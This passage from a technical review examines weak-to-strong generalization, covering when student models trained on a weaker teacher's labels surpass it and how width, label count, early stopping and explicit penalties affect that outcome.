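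The second model adds the student's width. Teacher and student each have their own random features, and only some input dimensions contain the truth. In the main simulation, there were 400 dimensions, 20 of them with the truth, and the teacher had 16 features, too few to represent it fully. The formulas of Zeinalpour and Najafi then give these ranges:

| Student's features | Weak labels with which a fully trained student wins |
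|---|---|
| 60 | more than about 133 |
| 120 | more than about 250 |
| 320 | about 45 to 143, or more than about 649 |
| 800 | about 41 to 387 |

Under the active-bottleneck principle, the scarcer of the two resources, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. Adding more of the other only reduces random variation. A student with 60 features is too narrow to copy its teacher, so extra weak labels never hurt it. A student with 800 features can represent any linear function of the 400 inputs, so only a shortage of labels keeps it from copying the teacher's errors, and above 400 labels it reproduces the teacher exactly. The student with 320 features fails over a wide range around 320 labels, where unpenalized regression is highly unstable.

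Width therefore has opposite effects depending on the number of labels. With 200 weak labels, the student outperforms its teacher when it has about 25 to 95 features, does worse with more, and outperforms it again above about 430. With unlimited labels, the narrow student needs neither early stopping nor a penalty to outperform its teacher, while the widest one needs one of them. These results are for infinitely large problems, but simulations with 400 dimensions matched them closely except where the numbers of labels and features were nearly equal.

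A student can also win after fitting every wrong label. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a linear classifier with many more features than weak labels. A few of its directions have large eigenvalues, and the truth is one of them. The student fits the mistaken labels by putting tiny weights on a huge number of other directions. On a new question, the contributions of those directions mostly cancel, so the overfitting is benign. If R is the ratio of the true signal to everything else in the student's output, its accuracy is

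½ + arctan(R)/π

That is 75% for R = 1 and 97% for R = 10. More weak labels can increase R even when the teacher is barely better than guessing. In one case that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the teacher trains on n true labels and the student has n³ features. As n grows, a student with fewer than n^1.2 weak labels does no better than guessing, while one with more approaches perfect accuracy. In simulations with n = 50, the student improved gradually.

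The theorem applies only when there are not too many weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once labels far outnumber features, or with fewer labels if the student's features give moderate weight to the direction the teacher wrongly treats as the true one. The second case matters for language models because a strong model may well represent the shortcut its teacher relies on, and overfitting would then no longer be benign.

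In the largest measurement of what happens as weak labels accumulate, Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than their teachers fell back to the teachers' level when pretrained on enough tokens. All their models used weight decay, which evidently did not prevent this. Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in their upper limit on labels. The comparison makes sense because width is no longer what limits a student larger than its teacher.

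More weak labels therefore increase the need for regularization whenever the student can represent the teacher's errors, but they don't necessarily require more training. In the fixed-feature theory, once labels are plentiful, the best training time doesn't depend on their number, so it becomes a smaller fraction of an epoch as labels are added.

### Better pretraining and worse teachers

Better pretraining makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee that it lasts. In the long simulations of Yao and colleagues, even students that started out well aligned with the truth overtook their teacher and then drifted back towards its level, so evidently they still needed to stop training early.

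The theorem guarantees success only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the truth, depending on the network's activation function. In the simulations, students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. The experiments on Pythia and OLMo checkpoints can't test the drift in language models, because every student trained for a single epoch. However, they do show that the gain levels off with more pretraining.

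Burns and colleagues also improved students' features by training them to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without human preferences, before training them as reward models on weak labels. The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though it also raised the ceiling. Adding oracle stopping brought PGR to 30–40%, so overtraining still reduced these students' gains after their features had improved.

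The largest models may need very little training to use their existing knowledge. On seven language tasks, the team also put five examples with weak labels in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. This worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. The comparison probably favors prompting, because the pretraining data may have included similar tasks.

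For linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, Wu and colleagues derive how the best stopping point moves. Suppose the truth occupies k₀ of the student's directions and the teacher learned from N noisy true labels. If the student has learned k directions when it stops, its error is at most about

k/N + (k₀/k)^(2a) × N^(1/b − 1)

up to constants and logarithms, where a and b measure how quickly the student's and teacher's eigenvalues fall. The first term is the teacher's error in the directions the student has learned, and the second is what gets through from the others. The best k is proportional to

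k₀^(2a/(2a + 1)) × N^(1/(b(2a + 1)))

With a = b = 2, the best k is k₀^(4/5) × N^(1/10), and the training time needed to learn k directions grows as k². If the teacher has a hundredth as many true labels, the best k falls by a factor of 1.6 and the best training time by a factor of 2.5. If the truth instead occupies a quarter as many directions, the best k falls by a factor of 3 and the best training time by a factor of about 9.

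Training should stop earlier when the student is better, because better pretraining can concentrate the truth in fewer directions, and also when the teacher is worse. A widening gap usually involves both, which is consistent with the early peaks Burns and colleagues found at large gaps. The theory suggests that the student's features matter more than the teacher's quality, but no language-model experiment has varied the two separately while tracking when performance peaks. The derivation also assumes that the teacher can represent the whole task and errs only because its training labels were noisy.

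A teacher with a systematic bias is harder to correct. Yao and colleagues' theorem limits the student's final squared distance from the truth, but the limit includes a term proportional to the square of the teacher's bias. Above a certain bias, the theorem gives no guarantee. In the active-bottleneck model, reducing the teacher from 16 to 8 features narrows the 320-feature student's lower range slightly, from 45–143 weak labels to 47–137.

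Weaker teachers may also be easier to copy. In Busbridge and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a student of fixed size matched its teacher's word probabilities more closely when the teacher was weaker. The teacher's size and the amount of data it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's loss. If the same is true in fine-tuning, the teacher's accuracy would be a better guide to when to stop training than the ratio of the two models' sizes. This still needs testing, because fine-tuning uses much less data and a narrower task.

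### Are explicit penalties more robust at scale?

The best argument for penalties is that stopping at the right time gets harder as the gap widens. A penalty limits what the student eventually learns, so it matters less when training ends. The confidence loss provides direct evidence for this, since it raised PGR and made the stopping point less important at the largest gaps anyone has tested.

The linear theory adds a second argument for a penalty. Without one, widening a student can make its weak-to-strong gains disappear and then return (see the ranges above). Wu, Chen and colleagues tune a ridge penalty together with the student's width and number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi read that work as showing that a wider student and more labels generally help when the penalty is tuned this way. An engineer who scales up a project with a well-tuned penalty is therefore less likely to land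 in a bad range. The chess students that performed worse after training than before it suggest that anchoring could help large language models too.

However, these arguments support some penalties much more than others. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, and the student models in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments returned to their teachers' level despite weight decay. The ANCHOR penalty on hidden states beat early stopping, but those experiments covered only small gaps. Nobody has tested an anchoring penalty on language models across a range of gaps.

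Better pretrained features may even favor early stopping over ridge. If pretraining concentrates the true signal in fewer directions that fine-tuning learns faster as models grow, ridge does more harm by shrinking that signal along with the errors. Anchoring reduces this harm only where the pretrained model already gives the right output.

Penalty settings also change with scale. The confidence loss used a higher maximum α for the largest students, and the loss slightly hurt small ones. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but an engineer without true labels could choose the wrong penalty strength.

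We also don't know whether larger students will keep copying fewer mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgments because they have learned from so much human text. Human errors could then be among the fast directions, which the student learns almost as soon as the truth, and neither early stopping nor a ridge penalty could separate the two. A penalty that favors the student's own pretrained answers could still help, but only if those answers are more accurate than the human labels.

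Penalties that preserve a strong student's own predictions can make it less sensitive to the stopping point when the gap is large, as the confidence loss did on yes-or-no tasks. The available evidence on weight decay suggests the opposite, and anchoring penalties have not yet been tested with large gaps. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that explicit penalties in general are more robust at scale.
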